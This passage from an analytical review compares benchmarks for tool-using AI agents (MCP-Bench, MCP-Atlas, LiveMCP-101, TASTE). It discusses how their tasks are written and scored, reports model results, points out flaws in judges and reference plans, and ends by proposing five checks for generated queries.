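| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 0.352 | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.428 |

These models almost always get formatting right, but their ratings for handling dependencies range from 0.22 to 0.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning now separates strong models from weak ones, and the comparison between models supports this. The contrast between 99% and 0.34 is less informative because the two figures measure different things.

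The judge's instructions make high ratings rare. Wang and colleagues tell it to default to 4 or 5 out of 10 and to count a portion of the task as imperfect if it contains even one redundant call. Making calls in parallel also raises the efficiency rating, though this saves time and isn't part of working out which tools to use. GPT-5 averaged 79 calls per task, compared with 16 for Qwen3-235B, so some of GPT-5's low efficiency rating may reflect thoroughness.

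The overall score understates the difference between models because it is a plain average of four parts, and nearly every model does well on one of them, the formatting group. Without that part, GPT-5's score falls from 0.75 to 0.67 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.43 to 0.26.

A more serious problem is that the agent sees only the fuzzed query, while the judge also sees the detailed task and has to rate task completion and tool choice against it. In the portfolio example, an agent could give a well-supported answer about which company looks strongest and still lose marks for leaving out a metric requested only in the detailed version. The judge is told that another interpretation of the fuzzed query may be valid, but not how to give credit for it.

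Each task in MCP-Bench has a detailed and a fuzzed wording, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two by also giving agents the detailed versions and scoring them in the same way. They report no such scores. The conference version, *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), gives the same results for the 20 models, and its main results don't include the comparison either. The low planning scores therefore can't show how much harder fuzzing made the tasks.

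### MCP-Atlas: a thousand prompts written by people

Human-written benchmarks can be large. For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues (2026) had people write 1,000 tasks for 36 servers and 220 tools. Their employer, Scale AI, is a data-labelling company, so it has more human writers available than most research groups. Bandi and colleagues say the cost of manual work has kept several other carefully checked benchmarks below 250 tasks.

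The writers usually chose their own servers. When some servers became underrepresented, Bandi and colleagues assigned them to writers, who had to think of a request that would naturally need at least one of them. So part of the collection also starts from tools, but a person chose the purpose of each request.

Prompts must not name a tool or server, or give obvious hints about arguments, such as keywords in quotation marks. Each task must have one correct answer that doesn't change over time. It must also require several tool calls and be impossible to solve from a model's memory. Domain experts review the first draft, and a second round of reviewers checks that the wording is natural and doesn't leak tool names. The agent sees between 10 and 25 tools, including distractors that often come from the same servers as the necessary ones.

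In the published example, a user asks for the abstract of Jane Castleman's 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" from a certain period. Both sub-goals are explicit, but the user doesn't say that the campaign data is in Notion, an app for notes and databases. One agent found the paper, but looked for the campaigns in a different data store and concluded that they weren't available. It never tried the Notion tools on its list.

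Bandi and colleagues score the final answer against a list of factual claims. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gives each claim 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and the agent passes if the average is at least 0.75. An agent can therefore use a different series of tool calls without losing points. In a check on 100 tasks, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time.

The advertising example has five claims: the paper's title, its abstract, a three-way tie for the best campaign, the three dates and the three localities. An agent that finds only the paper gets 2 out of 5, or 0.4. If it also reports one of the tied campaigns and gets half credit for the date and the locality, it reaches 0.6 and still fails. But the user asked about a single campaign, so the query doesn't make clear that a full answer has to list three.

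Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 54.1%, GPT-5 44.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.8%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error is about 3 points, small enough to distinguish the first two models but not the last two. All four models have since been overtaken.

Averaged over the models, the most common cause of failure was calling no tools (36% of failures). Wrong arguments accounted for 14%, whereas in GTA, arguments were the weakest skill for most models. Explicit wording might have prompted some of the agents that called no tools to use them, but Bandi and colleagues tested only one wording of each task.

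They hold back 500 of the tasks so that developers can't train on them, although an appendix lists all 1,000 among the materials for release. A private half can reveal leakage, because a model that has memorised the public half should do noticeably better on it than on the private half. But with 500 tasks in each half, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

### LiveMCP-101: machine drafts and expert revision

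Yin and colleagues used a model for more of the writing. OpenAI's o3 drafted queries from the descriptions of 260 tools, and experts then rewrote them with a model's help and discarded unrealistic ones. The remaining 101 tasks require an average of 5.4 tool calls and a maximum of 15.

The scoring allows for answers that change over time. Each task has a recorded plan with exact tool calls. At test time, one agent follows this plan while the agent being tested works from the query alone, and a judge compares the two results. Because both agents run at test time, they both get the current price if it has changed since the plan was recorded.

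The revised queries aren't especially implicit. In one, the user tells the agent to retrieve the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", divide each video's views by its length and put the figures in an Excel file. The user spells out nearly every step, so the agent has to infer only the call that looks up each video's details.

The recorded plan for this task also appears to contain a mistake, because it searches YouTube for "AI art generator tutorial" instead of the phrase the user gave. The plan runs without errors, and expert revision and three validation runs evidently didn't catch the mismatch. An agent that follows the user's instructions could therefore find five different videos and have its answer marked wrong.

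In the hardest sample, a father wants to take his son to see a basketball team whose name "owes a huge debt to a Spielberg sci-fi masterpiece" (presumably the Toronto Raptors and *Jurassic Park*). He also needs an Airbnb within a 12-minute walk of the arena, at $150 to $160 a night. The agent has to identify the team before it can search for a place to stay. This makes the task harder, but general knowledge is enough to solve the riddle, and few parents would give an assistant a clue instead of the team's name.

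On LiveMCP-101, GPT-5 completed 58.4% of the tasks, with a margin of error of almost 10 points, and o3 completed 46.5%. The most common failure was a correctly formatted argument with the wrong content, which affected 16% to 25% of tasks for the best models. This fits the expectation that arguments matter more when queries already give much of the plan. But LiveMCP-101 and MCP-Atlas also differ in their tools, models and ways of classifying errors, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

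### TASTE: starting from sequences of tools

Keren and colleagues aim for tasks that are difficult and that use varied sequences of tools. Their method, TASTE, creates tasks for the airline, retail and telephone-support settings of τ²-Bench. It first generates possible sequences of tools, then builds a task around each one.

To find sequences that make sense, they use a simple statistical model that chooses each tool on the basis of the two before it. A language model labels sample sequences as plausible or implausible, and the statistical model keeps separate counts for the two groups. It favours a tool *t* in proportion to

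(*S*⁺(*t*) / *S*⁻(*t*)^λ)^*T*,

where *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ are how often *t* follows the same two tools in plausible and implausible sequences. The parameter λ sets the weight of the implausible examples, and *T* sets how strongly the model favours high ratios.

Suppose an agent has just looked up a booking and cancelled it. Issuing a voucher comes next in 30% of plausible sequences and 10% of implausible ones, while changing the booking comes next in 1% of plausible sequences and 20% of implausible ones. If λ and *T* are both 1, the ratios of plausible to implausible are 3 and 0.05, so the model is 60 times as likely to choose the voucher as the booking change. In the airline setting, this approach produced plausible sequences 86.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when tools were picked at random.

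Keren and colleagues then sort 2,000 sequences into groups and keep the most central one from each, because they want sequences that represent common patterns, not rare ones. By their measure, the selected sequences differ from one another by up to 124% more than those in the original benchmark. Asking a language model directly for sequences gave less variety. 100 airline sequences from GPT-6 Luna included 56 distinct ones, compared with 68 from TASTE.

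Next, a model writes a scenario, database records and detailed instructions for a simulated user. As in MCP-Bench, this first version is deliberately explicit. A second model then makes the user vaguer and less cooperative and adds decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

The table compares success rates on a corrected version of τ²-Bench with those on the new tasks, when Gemini 3 Flash plays the user.

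| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telephone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |

Gemini 3 Flash had scored near the maximum on the original tasks in two of the three settings, but its score fell by at least 35 points in all three on the new tasks. It had tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the original airline tasks but finished 30 points behind on the new ones. High scores on the original tasks therefore didn't guarantee that an agent could handle other tasks in the same setting.

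Keren and colleagues compared explicit and altered versions of their own tasks, which share the same tool sequences, and success rates were 36% to 55% lower on the altered ones. Vaguer wording is only one possible reason for the drop, because the alterations also include decoys, mistaken users and demands that the company's rules forbid. Making one change at a time would show how much of the drop comes from the wording.

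To check that a task is solvable, an agent attempts it with a shuffled list of the correct calls and some of the arguments missing. When this check was tried on existing tasks, where the faulty ones were already known, 97% of the retail tasks it accepted were valid, but so were about 90% of all the retail tasks. The published figures imply that it caught seven of the nine faulty retail tasks and accepted 83% of the valid ones. At the same rates, if half of a set of newly generated tasks were faulty, only about 79% of the accepted tasks would be valid.

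### Five checks for a generated query

A generated query meant to test planning should pass five checks. Programs, including language models, can do part of each check.

| Check | What a program can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The query names no tools | Look for tool and server names, then test whether search software finds the necessary tools from the query alone | Ordinary words such as "search" can trigger false alarms |
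| It lists no actions | Have a model mark the calls in the reference chain that the query states | The model can misjudge indirect wording |
| It contains every necessary fact | Trace each argument to the query or to an earlier tool result | Facts in other words, such as "next weekend", or reasonable assumptions |
| An agent can solve it | Run the reference chain several times and check the outcome | The chain may answer a different question |
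| It has a plausible purpose | Have a model rate it | The model may approve a request that nobody would make |

The third check is the easiest to automate when arguments are exact. It would catch the hotel number 700022612 in TRAJECT-Bench, which appears in neither wording of the query. The fourth check needs human review as well as a program, because LiveMCP-101's YouTube plan would run without errors while searching for the wrong phrase.

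Researchers should run all five checks on the final wording, since fuzzing can remove a fact that the detailed version contained. They should also publish how many queries fail each one. Wang and colleagues filtered and inspected the tasks in MCP-Bench, but without rejection rates it is hard to tell how much the model got right on its own.

Checking plausibility relies most on human judgement, and the best judges are people who do the kind of work the query describes. A doctor could confirm that asking for a Cockcroft-Gault estimate is normal, even though the query fails the first check. Deleting every such query would make a benchmark less like real use. Researchers could instead keep these queries, label them as explicit and report their scores separately.
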